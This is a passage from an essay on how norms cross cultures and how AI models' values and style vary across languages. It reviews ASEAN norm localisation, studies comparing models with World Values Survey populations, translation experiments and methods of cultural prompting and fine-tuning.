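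The second idea did much worse. After the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, Surin Pitsuwan, Thailand's foreign minister, proposed "flexible engagement", which would let members comment openly on one another's domestic affairs when these affected the region. It drew partly on international ideas about human rights and humanitarian intervention. Surin had already softened it by leaving out any mention of coercion or sanctions, and he dropped the term in 1998 after strong opposition. Acharya explains the difference between the two cases as follows:

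| | Cooperative security | Flexible engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing norm it challenged | Keeping outside powers out of the region, which members already doubted | Non-interference, which most members still valued |
| Local supporters | An established network of research institutes | Mainly two politicians, whom their peers saw as agents of the West |
| Local ideas it could build on | Avoiding military blocs, and an Indonesian doctrine of "regional resilience" | None |
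| Expected effect on ASEAN | A larger role in Asia and the Pacific | A risk of breaking up |
| Result | A new security organisation | A few weak policy instruments |

Power alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. The United States at first opposed the idea that succeeded, while the one that failed was closer to what Western governments wanted. But two cases from one organisation are not enough to show which of the differences in the table mattered most.

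Acharya treats the first case as a success, and in many ways it was. But the pruning removed the parts that would have restricted governments most, including any scrutiny of how they treated their own citizens. When Surin tried to bring some of that scrutiny back, his colleagues refused. This is much the same as Levitt and Merry's dilemma, but harder, because the governments doing the pruning were the ones the missing parts would have restrained. Acharya suggests that a localised norm may still lead to deeper change as people become used to it.

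Sometimes an outside norm does replace a local one. Acharya cites a comparison of two campaigns by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. A campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded around 1900 because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve women's status as part of strengthening the nation. A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists had come to see the practice as part of their identity. It seems to matter a great deal whether people within the culture are already arguing for the change.

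### Is the universal norm only someone else's local norm?

People who say that adaptation has diluted a norm may be assuming that the original was universal, which critics have long doubted. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations, which was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, against a statement based only on the values of Western Europe and America. Acharya similarly criticises scholars who assume a contest between good global norms and bad local ones. The objection also applies to AI models, because a developer who calls "put your own wishes first" a universal principle may be exporting an American preference.

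The history is more mixed than the objection suggests. The Declaration's drafters included P. C. Chang from China and Charles Malik from Lebanon, and Hansa Mehta of India helped change "all men" to "all human beings". But much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote, so these examples only partly answer the objection.

A better reply is that a norm's place of origin doesn't determine who may reasonably hold it. Confucian filial piety was once an import in Korea and Vietnam. ASEAN defended non-interference as its own tradition, but the principle is also standard in international law. Acharya notes that groups can borrow such legal norms and make them part of their identity. If borrowed norms can become local, foreign origin alone doesn't disqualify human rights.

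People can also criticise their own customs without a foreign standard. The New York Review of Books, reviewing MacIntyre's book, discusses Aristotle's example of an old homicide law at Cyme, a Greek city. The citizens could abandon the law after deciding that it relied on bad evidence and did not fit their other principles about justice. MacIntyre also thought a tradition could learn from a rival. Cooper explains that MacIntyre considered it rational to adopt a new way of thinking if it solves problems the old one recognised but couldn't solve, and explains why the old one couldn't solve them.

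Suppose a village expects children to live near their parents and support them, but has no jobs left. Children who stay cannot support their parents, so the rule now defeats one of its own purposes. If the villagers come to count money sent from abroad as care, they have changed the rule for reasons they already accepted.

The objection does show that developers should be careful about what they call universal. A rule against locking up an adult daughter's passport is much easier to defend to people everywhere than advice that she should put her career before her parents. Both could be called "autonomy", so a developer that bases its limits on human rights should say which it means.

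### Local reasons for a shared principle

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to treat the woman's choice as her own wherever she lives. In English the assistant might say that she is an adult. In a society influenced by Confucian thought, it could add that success abroad may bring honour to her parents, as the *Classic of Filial Piety* recommends. This kind of grafting gives her an argument that her parents might accept.

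But the local reason covers fewer cases than the principle. If she wants to leave for a badly paid job, or to live with a partner her parents dislike, the move may bring them no honour. An assistant trained on many examples where leaving does bring honour might learn that daughters may leave only when it benefits the family, and tell this woman that she has to stay. Its answers would then contradict the principle still written in the developer's documents.

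It could check for this by testing both versions of the question. The advice can differ, since a badly paid job abroad may be a poor idea and a break with her parents may be painful. But in both cases the assistant should treat the decision as hers. If it does so only when the job is impressive, it is following the local reason instead of the principle.

The assistant also has to be honest about the tradition it draws on. Surin was Thai, yet his colleagues thought he was promoting a Western agenda, and people may be more suspicious of a foreign company's product that quotes Confucius to them. They would have good reason to be if it mentioned the passage about honouring one's parents but left out the advice against travelling far. The assistant could instead say that people in the tradition disagree, and give both the reading that supports her parents and the one that supports her. The developer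 could then apply MacIntyre's standard by asking people who hold the value whether they recognise it in the answer.

Sometimes no familiar reason supports the principle. The assistant can then tell the woman that many people, including some in her own country, think she is free to leave even if her family gains nothing. Her parents will probably find this less convincing than an argument about honour, but it is true and applies to her situation.

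## How do models' values vary across languages when nobody asks them to adapt?

The adaptations described so far were mostly deliberate. Pixar chose the green peppers, and the women in Hong Kong chose to put new words to old laments. But a model may answer differently in Hindi and in Russian without anyone having chosen the difference. Developers need to know about such differences before they decide whether to add others deliberately.

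### What Anthropic counted

The study of Claude's values mentioned earlier, which Anthropic published in July 2026, used 309,815 anonymised conversations from Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. Each involved a subjective task, in which Claude had to make a judgement or weigh one thing against another. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most used on the site, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

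The researchers began with the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had identified in earlier conversations and grouped similar ones by hand until 339 remained. Claude then read each conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, which produced about 105 million entries.

Nobody can compare that many entries by eye, so the researchers used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that finds which values tend to occur together and combines them into a few scales. For example, replies that Claude marked as warm were often encouraging too, and less often rigorous, so one scale could run from warmth to rigour. The analysis produced four scales, which Anthropic calls axes:

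| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages that lean each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
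| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most across languages in warmth and rigour, and in candour and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more readily affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

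Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, because people may use Claude for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often and Russian speakers for code reviews, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it handled the same request the same way in both languages. Controlling for users' values matters because people who write warmly tend to get warm replies, and the study was meant to measure Claude's own contribution. But users still experience the effects that these controls remove, so the difference they notice could be larger or smaller than the one Anthropic measured.

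### How large the differences are

Anthropic reports the differences between models in standard deviations, which measure how widely conversations are spread along an axis. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 of a standard deviation and towards depth by 0.23. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17, and towards deference and brevity by 0.14 each. Opus 4.6 stayed closer to the middle, leaning towards brevity, deference and rigour by 0.08 to 0.10.

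These effects are small. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 of a standard deviation apart on deference and caution, the widest gap between any two models on that axis. If the positions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. A user could easily miss this difference in a single reply but might notice it after a few months.

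The order of the languages in the table shows which ones lie towards each end, but not how far apart they are, so the warmest of the 20 may be only slightly warmer than the next. Anthropic does think the differences could matter to users. Its example is two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

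The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. According to The Decoder, that is 15% of the variation left after the controls. Claude could therefore score the same in two languages on all four axes and still mention duty to parents more often in one of them. Family duty comes up in only a small share of conversations, so a method that looks for the broadest patterns is likely to miss it.

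The axes also don't show whose side Claude takes. "Deference" here means accommodating the user, so the Arabic result doesn't show that Claude defers to elders or tradition in Arabic, though that reading fits a familiar stereotype. If the woman with the job offer wrote in Arabic and had already half decided to leave, a more deferential Claude would be more likely to help her leave.

Warmth could have a similar effect on her. A reply that affirms her ideas will encourage her to leave or stay, whichever she is already leaning toward, while a more rigorous one might ask how she knows that her parents will manage. The two replies could give her parents' wishes the same weight and still lead her to different decisions.

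### A local norm or an accident of the data

Claude itself did the labelling, which could bias the results. According to The Decoder, the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. If Sonnet mistakes an ordinary Hindi courtesy for special warmth, the result reflects how Sonnet reads Hindi more than how Claude behaves in it. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias.

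If the differences are real, they could have several causes. Anthropic has much more training data in some languages than in others, and its efforts to give Claude consistent values may work better where data is plentiful. Claude may also learn a different manner from a language that appears in the data mainly through professional documents than from one that appears mainly through casual conversation. Or it may be following real conversational norms, which differ between languages.

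Anthropic says it does not yet know how much of the variation is desirable. In Claude's constitution, the company asks for warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't say how these should vary by language. It admits that the values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", and it has not yet asked users in each language what they would prefer.

hilaryan (2026), a product manager with ten years' experience in multilingual software, argues in *One Model, Many Personalities* that imposing English-style rigour on every language would be its own bias, perhaps a worse one. But she also thinks that some of the variation almost certainly reflects whatever training text was available, and that only people who know a language and its market well can tell a cultural norm from a side effect of the training data. She adds that a company selling a product in 30 markets may be shipping 30 slightly different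 products, and that testers who work in English will not notice.

Claude's Hindi seems to pass through something like House's cultural filter, but nobody designed that filter. House required such filters to be checked against research, and nobody has checked this one against research on how Hindi speakers give advice.

### How researchers compare a model with a population

Anthropic compared Claude's responses across languages, while most other researchers study cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers resemble those of a particular people. They usually rely on the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about family, religion, work and politics. They ask a model similar questions and measure how far its answers are from each country's.

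A small invented example shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should live near their parents. A researcher has the answers of a country's population, and collects 100 answers from a model:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| The model | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% |

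One way to compare the two rows is to count everyone who agrees at all, which gives 70% for both the people and the model. Another is to count how many of the model's answers would have to change to make the rows identical. That number is 35 out of 100, because the model has 30 too few strong agreements and 5 too few strong disagreements. The first measure doesn't show that the model gives mild opinions about family where people in this country have strong feelings.

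Researchers also have to combine many questions into one score, often a correlation, which shows whether the model and the population rank topics in the same order. Suppose 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of people support four things, and the model's figures are 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model is 20 points too low on all four.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a different weakness in using a simple distance when they tested ten models on 20 countries in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They used a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The models' scores stayed close to the middle whichever country they were asked about. India therefore seemed to be the models' best match, but only because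 its own scores are close to the world average.

To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the world average by the model's distance from that country. A high ratio means the model came close to an unusual country. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13, while Bangladesh came last with 0.59. A model that gave the world average for every country would score about 1. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below that, which means the world average was closer to their values than the model's answers were.

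### Why fluency does not bring agreement

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to test whether models pick up a people's values along with its language. If so, a developer could improve a model's Danish and expect its answers to reflect Danish values more closely too. The researchers chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, so the language is a fairly good clue to the culture.

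Rystrøm and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying some random people on a topic and report the replies, rather than give its own opinion. They did not name a country, so only the language of the request indicated who these people might be. Another model sorted the imagined replies into for and against, and they compared the share in favour with the real share in the World Values Survey.

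In all four languages, the Gemma models that were better at the language also matched its speakers' opinions better. The OpenAI models followed this pattern only in English. In Danish and Portuguese there was no clear relationship, and in Dutch the more capable models matched Dutch opinion less well. When they wrote in English, all six models were closer to American opinion than to the opinion of English speakers in general. When they wrote in Dutch, five were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. Three showed the same bias towards American opinion in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

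One reason for the gap is that tests of language ability mostly have right answers. A model can learn to choose the correct Danish verb or summarise a Danish article without learning how many Danes approve of divorce. Most post-training also takes place in English, so a model may learn its manners and opinions in English and then express them in Danish. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help up to a point, because a model has to understand the question, but that other influences then matter more. This would explain why greater language ability helped the smaller Gemma models but mostly did not help the OpenAI models.

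The best predictor of how well a model matched a population was how consistent its answers were. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models about the same topics repeatedly in different words, and the answers varied more than those of repeated samples of real people. A model that reports 70% support for something on one occasion and 40% on the next cannot match a stable population both times. So part of the apparent cultural mismatch is noise, and a later model could score better just by answering more consistently.

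The highest correlations between a model and a population were about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the survey correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. A researcher would therefore have predicted Danish opinion better by asking Americans than by asking any of these models in Danish. The models are now old. Newer ones write better Danish, but the study gives no reason to assume that this has made their values more Danish.

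### When the form of the question changes the answer

Someone who thinks family duty is very important will usually say so whether "very important" is the first option or the last. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether this holds for five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, reversed the order of the options, and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words.

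These changes altered the models' answers without affecting what the questions meant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across countries was 0.114, and a change of format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Two researchers who listed the same options in opposite orders might therefore conclude that the same model resembled different countries.

In a more practical task, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which version they preferred. Some preferences shifted a lot when the researchers asked a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating, or told it that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager, although people in both roles should want a good letter.

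Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and concluded that it valued the lives of some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they forced the model to choose. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o selected it in every comparison.

The second result shows that the ranking was partly a product of the question. It does not prove that the model is impartial, since a biased model could also answer "no preference." People rarely ask an assistant to choose between lives without allowing a neutral answer, so the forced choice is a poor guide to how it will treat them.

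Khan and colleagues think surveys of models still have some value, and they recommend that researchers publish their plans before collecting data and test whether their results hold when the format changes. Anthropic's approach avoids the format problem because it studies replies to real requests, which contain no numbered options. But nobody has answers to the same requests from 5,000 Hindi-speaking advisers, so researchers can't compare Claude's Hindi replies with what Hindi speakers would say, as they can with survey answers.

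### What models do when they translate

Translation gives researchers a firmer basis for comparison because there is a source text. The eighteenth-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* is full of things that are hard to translate, including medicines, rites, proverbs and forms of address. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, selected 500 passages containing them and had eight models translate the passages into Japanese. Sixteen students and professors, half Chinese and half Japanese, rated the results alongside a respected translation by Ito Sohei without knowing which was which.

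In one passage, the Chinese text describes someone suddenly in great demand as a steaming hot bun that everybody is trying to grab. Ito kept the bun and added a short note in brackets explaining that it meant a popular person. Several models used a standard Japanese idiom for someone much sought after, and others wrote that the person had become popular. Japanese readers would understand every version immediately, but they would learn about the bun only from Ito's. His solution is close to Appiah's thick translation, while the models did what Berman complained of when translators replaced foreign proverbs with local ones.

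This was typical. In more than 80% of cases the models either domesticated a passage or foreignised it, without combining the two as Ito did here, and all of them preferred domestication. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, domesticated more often than the others. Their translations were no better, averaging 3.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.66 for the other models and 4.27 for Ito. Reasoning models were also more likely to add information that was not in the Chinese.

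The models did best with objects, plants and animals, and worst with social customs, such as etiquette and honorifics that depend on who is speaking to whom. Wang and Di suggest that customs are harder because the models must infer relationships that the text does not spell out. An assistant has the same difficulty with the woman's family, because it knows only what she mentions about them.

The raters disagreed about what makes a translation good, as translators have since Cicero. The Chinese raters cared more about faithfulness to Chinese culture, and the Japanese raters about what was appropriate in Japanese. Age and training also mattered. Japanese professors gave Ito's translation 4.52 for readability, but students gave it only 3.70, lower than they gave some of the models. The students wanted prose that was easy to follow, while the professors wanted it to sound like an old and important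 book.

That disagreement may help explain the models' preference. If most of the people who rate answers during post-training judge as the students did, training will reward the smooth local idiom over the bun with a note, and the model will domesticate even if nobody chose that as a policy. This is a guess, because Wang and Di did not examine how the models were trained. Their study also covers only one novel and two languages with much shared history, and the models date from 2025.

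### An e-mail that admits too much

Models do not adapt everything by default, though. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.5 five e-mails in which an American employee writes to a supervisor to ask for more time, refuse an invitation, disagree, apologise or say thank you. Told only to translate them into Japanese, the model dropped most of the pronouns, as Japanese does. But it kept the American first names and added only a polite suffix, although a Japanese employee would use the supervisor's surname.

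The researchers then tried a second instruction, which named the reader as a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitable tone, and a third, which also explained Japanese business etiquette. The surnames appeared with the second, and some job titles with the third. Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated how appropriate the e-mails were on a seven-point scale:

| Instruction | Average rating for appropriateness | Average willingness to do what the e-mail asks |
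|---|---|---|
| Translate | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Translate for a Japanese supervisor | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Translate, with an explanation of etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Most readers already found the plain translation acceptable, and most of the improvement in appropriateness came from naming the reader. The further gain from explaining etiquette was too small to distinguish from chance. The next section discusses how well such instructions work for changing a model's values.

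The e-mail asking for more time suggests that manners and content are hard to separate. In the original, the American employee explains that a colleague's data is out of date. The third Japanese version also mentions "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as self-deprecation, a normal way to soften a request in Japanese, and a Japanese supervisor would probably read it that way. But the employee had admitted no such failure, and may not read Japanese well enough to notice the addition. If the delay later led to a dispute, the phrase would look like an admission of fault. Jerome's critics complained of the opposite, that he had left out a title of respect.

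### Local wording, unchanged positions

Tenzer and colleagues distinguish between the values a model expresses and its communication style, a distinction that much of the research on cultural alignment overlooks. A model could agree in a survey that subordinates should defer to their superiors and still write a blunt e-mail to a superior. It could also use the right honorifics without changing its views on the matter being discussed, which may be more common.

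*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model than those in Anthropic's study, the 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries disagree most. He also rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son has just come out, and whose own parents say the son should be told that homosexuality is wrong.

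Claude's answers to the survey questions correlated most strongly with those from Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand (both about 0.84 to 0.85). The United States ranked 14th, and Libya ranked last at 0.28. So "American" doesn't quite describe Claude's values, at least on these subjects.

Pourdavood also reports that on most of the questions Claude's position was more extreme than that of any country. A country's average combines people who answer 1 with people who answer 10, so many individuals, including many Swedes, would also be more extreme than every national average. Because he chose the most divisive questions, the finding doesn't extend to subjects on which most societies agree.

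He then began each request for advice with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of a country. Using 12 countries, from Sweden to Egypt, produced 660 replies. A second run of Claude rated each reply on the original survey scale, and a human check of 40 replies agreed closely with its ratings. Claude's tone changed modestly with the country, but the average shift in its position was indistinguishable from zero in all 12 countries.

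Pourdavood regards this as a sign that Claude's training has fixed one culture's values in place. It could also be sensible restraint. A person's country is weak evidence of what they believe, as the survey of patients in Los Angeles showed for ethnicity. A parent in Egypt who asks a foreign assistant about a gay son may want something other than the majority view in Egypt.

These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic mostly measured how Claude treats the person it is talking to, while Pourdavood measured which side it takes on disputed questions. Anthropic's users also wrote in 20 languages, whereas Pourdavood's imaginary users all wrote in English and only named a country. Claude could well be warmer in Hindi than in Russian and still give the parent the same advice in both.

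A small experiment by the online magazine The Argument suggests the same thing. The magazine's writer paid human translators to put questions about values, some of them requests for advice, into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked three models each question three times in each language. The writer concluded that the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that language shapes thought, is probably false for AI models. Repeating the questions was useful because the answers varied substantially even within one language. A difference between a model's Hindi and French replies means little unless it is larger than the difference between two of its French replies.

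If this pattern holds for newer models, they domesticate their wording by default but leave much of their moral outlook unchanged. Venuti objected to this combination in translated books. The woman with the job offer might get a reply in warm, idiomatic Hindi that weighs her parents' wishes much as an adviser in Hamburg would.

The evidence for the pattern comes from different models doing different tasks, so a developer should test it directly. It could ask one model her question many times in each language, including versions in which she is inclined to stay. People who grew up speaking each language could then rate the tone of each reply and, separately, how much weight it gave her parents' wishes. If only the tone varied, the developer could ask speakers of each language whether they liked it. If the weight varied too, the model would already be treating daughters differently depending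 on the language they write in, and the developer would have to decide whether to defend or correct that.

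## How well does deliberate adaptation to a culture work?

A developer that finds its model too Western for Indian users has four main options. It can tell the model to answer as an Indian would, show it how Indians answered a survey, train it further on material about India, or build a separate model for the country. The first two are inexpensive and often bring a model's survey answers closer to a country's. Training has had more mixed results, and hardly anyone has tested whether these methods lead to better advice.

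### Telling a model which country it comes from

The simplest method is cultural prompting, which adds a sentence about a country to the model's instructions. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) used "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name, then asked the models ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust, national pride and respect for authority. Social scientists use people's answers to these questions to place countries on a map with two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Eren and colleagues placed the models on the same map and measured the straight-line distance between each model's position and the country's.

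They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the prompt named no country, all five landed close together near the self-expression end, far from most of the world. Naming the country brought every model closer on average:

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Country named | Instruction found by automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
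| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

For the last column, a second language model proposed many instructions, and a program kept those that brought the answers closest to the survey. The program chose the instructions using four-fifths of the countries at a time, and the table gives the results for the countries left out each time. Four models did better with these instructions than with the plain sentence, but Llama 3.3 did worse.

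Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, had developed this test for OpenAI's models and 107 countries and territories. Naming the country in the prompt helped for 71% of them and reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, but the results were very uneven. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The distance from Finland, which GPT-4o had matched almost exactly when the prompt named no country, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

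Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found a similarly surprising result for France. They gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, 50 times for each of six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance from the countries' scores for seven of the eight models. But when told to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French. Adding up the survey's six dimensions, GPT-5 was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. One or two questions produced most of the differences on each dimension, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, a developer can't assume that naming a country helps, and should check the countries its model already matches as well as those it doesn't.

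### Showing a model how people answered

Cultural prompting relies on whatever the model already associates with a country. A developer can instead put some survey answers from that country in the prompt. Choenni and Shutova (2025) did this in *Self-Alignment*, using 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences that other researchers had made from World Values Survey questions. Each blank has two possible answers, such as "important" and "unimportant". Before each sentence, Choenni and Shutova placed five others completed with the country's majority answer.

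Llama 3 8B, answering in English, did not reliably give the American majority's answer on 117 of the 237 sentences. With the five examples, it gave that answer more often on 73% of these. Examples that shared words with the test sentence worked better than random ones, and their order made no difference. The method also helped four other models and worked in other languages, though to varying degrees.

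Part of this gain may be shallow, because a model told that family and friends are important can predict the next answer without any information about the country.

A more serious problem is that Choenni and Shutova counted only the majority answer as correct. If 60% of a country agrees with a statement, a model that agrees every time gets full marks without ever representing the other 40%.

### Three targets for a country that disagrees with itself

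*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully adopts a particular view on request. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

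Suppose that in the country of the woman with the job offer, 60% of people think a daughter should stay if her parents ask her to, and 40% think she should decide for herself. She asks the assistant whether to go:

| Target | What the model tells her | What 100 women in her position would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of reasonable views | "Many people here would say you should stay, because your parents are counting on you. Many others would say that this is your decision, and that you can care for your parents from abroad." | All 100 hear both views |
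| Adopt a requested view | If the request is for the first view: "Stay. Your parents need you more than this company does." If it is for the second: "It's your life, so go if you want the job." | Each hears the view that someone requested |
| Match the population | Either "You should stay" or "You should decide for yourself", but not both | About 60 hear the first and 40 the second |

Matching the population is useful to a researcher testing a questionnaire before giving it to real people. When someone asks for advice, though, it leaves the view they hear to chance. If the 100 women are divided 60 to 40, and the model can't tell who thinks what, only about 52 of them will hear the view they already hold (60% of the 60 and 40% of the 40). A model that always gave the majority view would agree with 60 of them, but it would tell every woman in the minority to stay. Good advice needn't agree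 with the person who asked for it, but this example shows that a model can represent a population perfectly and still suit its members rather badly.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes cultural alignment under the second target, adopting a requested view. But the instruction "answer as a person from this country" doesn't specify which person, and a model may default to the majority. In a commercial product, the developer or a business usually writes the instruction, so the woman might also hear a view she never requested.

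Showing the range is the closest of the three to the thick reply described earlier, but it is hard to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of public support or having someone rule out certain answers. Both views in the example easily qualify. If the country were divided 97 to 3, giving the two views equal space would suggest an even split, while a 5% minimum would exclude the minority view however good the reasons for it. The model could state how much support each view has, though Sorensen and colleagues noted that the models of the time struggled to do this. Training models to show a range of views may have become easier since then. An earlier system used separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one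 small model to present several views.

Ordinary post-training seems to make matching a population harder. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models with survey respondents before and after post-training, using a measure of difference where 0 means identical distributions of answers. Google's Gemma 7B went from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States. Training therefore moved the model away from both populations, rather than simply making it more American. The models' answers also generally became less varied.

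### Further training on a culture's values

Fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) changes the model itself. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate add-on, called an adapter, for each of ten cultures, which they defined by language and region. A developer could switch on the Korean adapter for Korean users and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers tried three kinds of training material: answers to the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles about the culture, and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms.

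Instead of using another survey, Adilazuarda and colleagues tested the models on a practical task, judging whether texts in each culture's language, 68,607 in all, were offensive. To check whether each adapter did best on its own culture, they divided its score on that culture's texts by the best score any adapter achieved on them, then averaged the results over the ten cultures. For example, if the Korean adapter scored 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter, the Turkish one, scored 40, Korea would contribute 0.75. The average would be 1 if every adapter did best on its own culture.

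| Training material | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and everyday situations | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Survey answers, situations and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding everyday situations helped all three models, though it helped Gemma and Qwen only slightly. Adding Wikipedia as well removed the gain, so the claim in the paper's summary that narratives consistently improved distinctiveness is too strong. Situations may help because survey answers are so general. People in two countries can agree that family is very important and still disagree about what a guest may say to a grandmother.

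Training for culture also affected other abilities. The original Llama scored 45 on a test of general knowledge. It scored 43 after training on survey answers, 20 after training on situations alone, and 50 after training on both. Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that the low scores came mainly from models becoming worse at following instructions. In the offensiveness test, however, training on the survey made Llama better at following instructions, which has nothing to do with understanding a culture. Its share of unusable answers fell from 21% to 11%.

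*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) uses a related method, which trains models on simulated conversations in which models act out social situations. This improved several models' agreement with cultural values, but the conversations may also pass on any stereotypes in the model that generated them.

Developers often avoid collecting local material at all by translating English examples of good and bad answers. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, tested whether this gives a Japanese model English speakers' morals. The test used two collections of short sentences about behaviour, which people had labelled as morally wrong or not. Japanese people had labelled one, and people in the United States, Canada and Britain the other. Jinnai translated each collection into the other language, trained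 three Japanese models on 14,000 examples from each version, and measured how often they agreed with Japanese judgements:

| Training examples | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese judgements, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese judgements, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| English speakers' judgements, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| English speakers' judgements, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

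All three models learned more about Japanese morality from Japanese people's judgements presented in English than from foreigners' judgements presented in Japanese, although for Swallow the difference was under one percentage point.

Jinnai then tried the kind of general preference data that developers more often use. This meant translating English speakers' requests into Japanese and having CALM2 write two answers to each. A scoring model, trained mostly on English and Spanish messages, chose the better one. Training on these choices raised CALM2's agreement with Japanese judgements from 55.6% to 72.1%, and lowered its agreement with English speakers' judgements from 75.4% to 61.2%. (The paper's conclusion says that both improved, but its own results contradict this.)

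Preference data from abroad shifted the model's moral judgements in Japanese, mostly for the better by Japanese standards. Jinnai suspects that the model's score on the English test fell because so much training in Japanese had weakened its English. But in Japanese it still scored below the 78.4% achieved by training on Japanese judgements. The translated preferences seem to have missed some of what those judgements captured. For example, the Japanese labellers considered gambling addiction wrong. The model trained on their judgements gave the same answer, while the one trained on translated preferences answered that there wasn't enough information to decide.

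### Models built for one country

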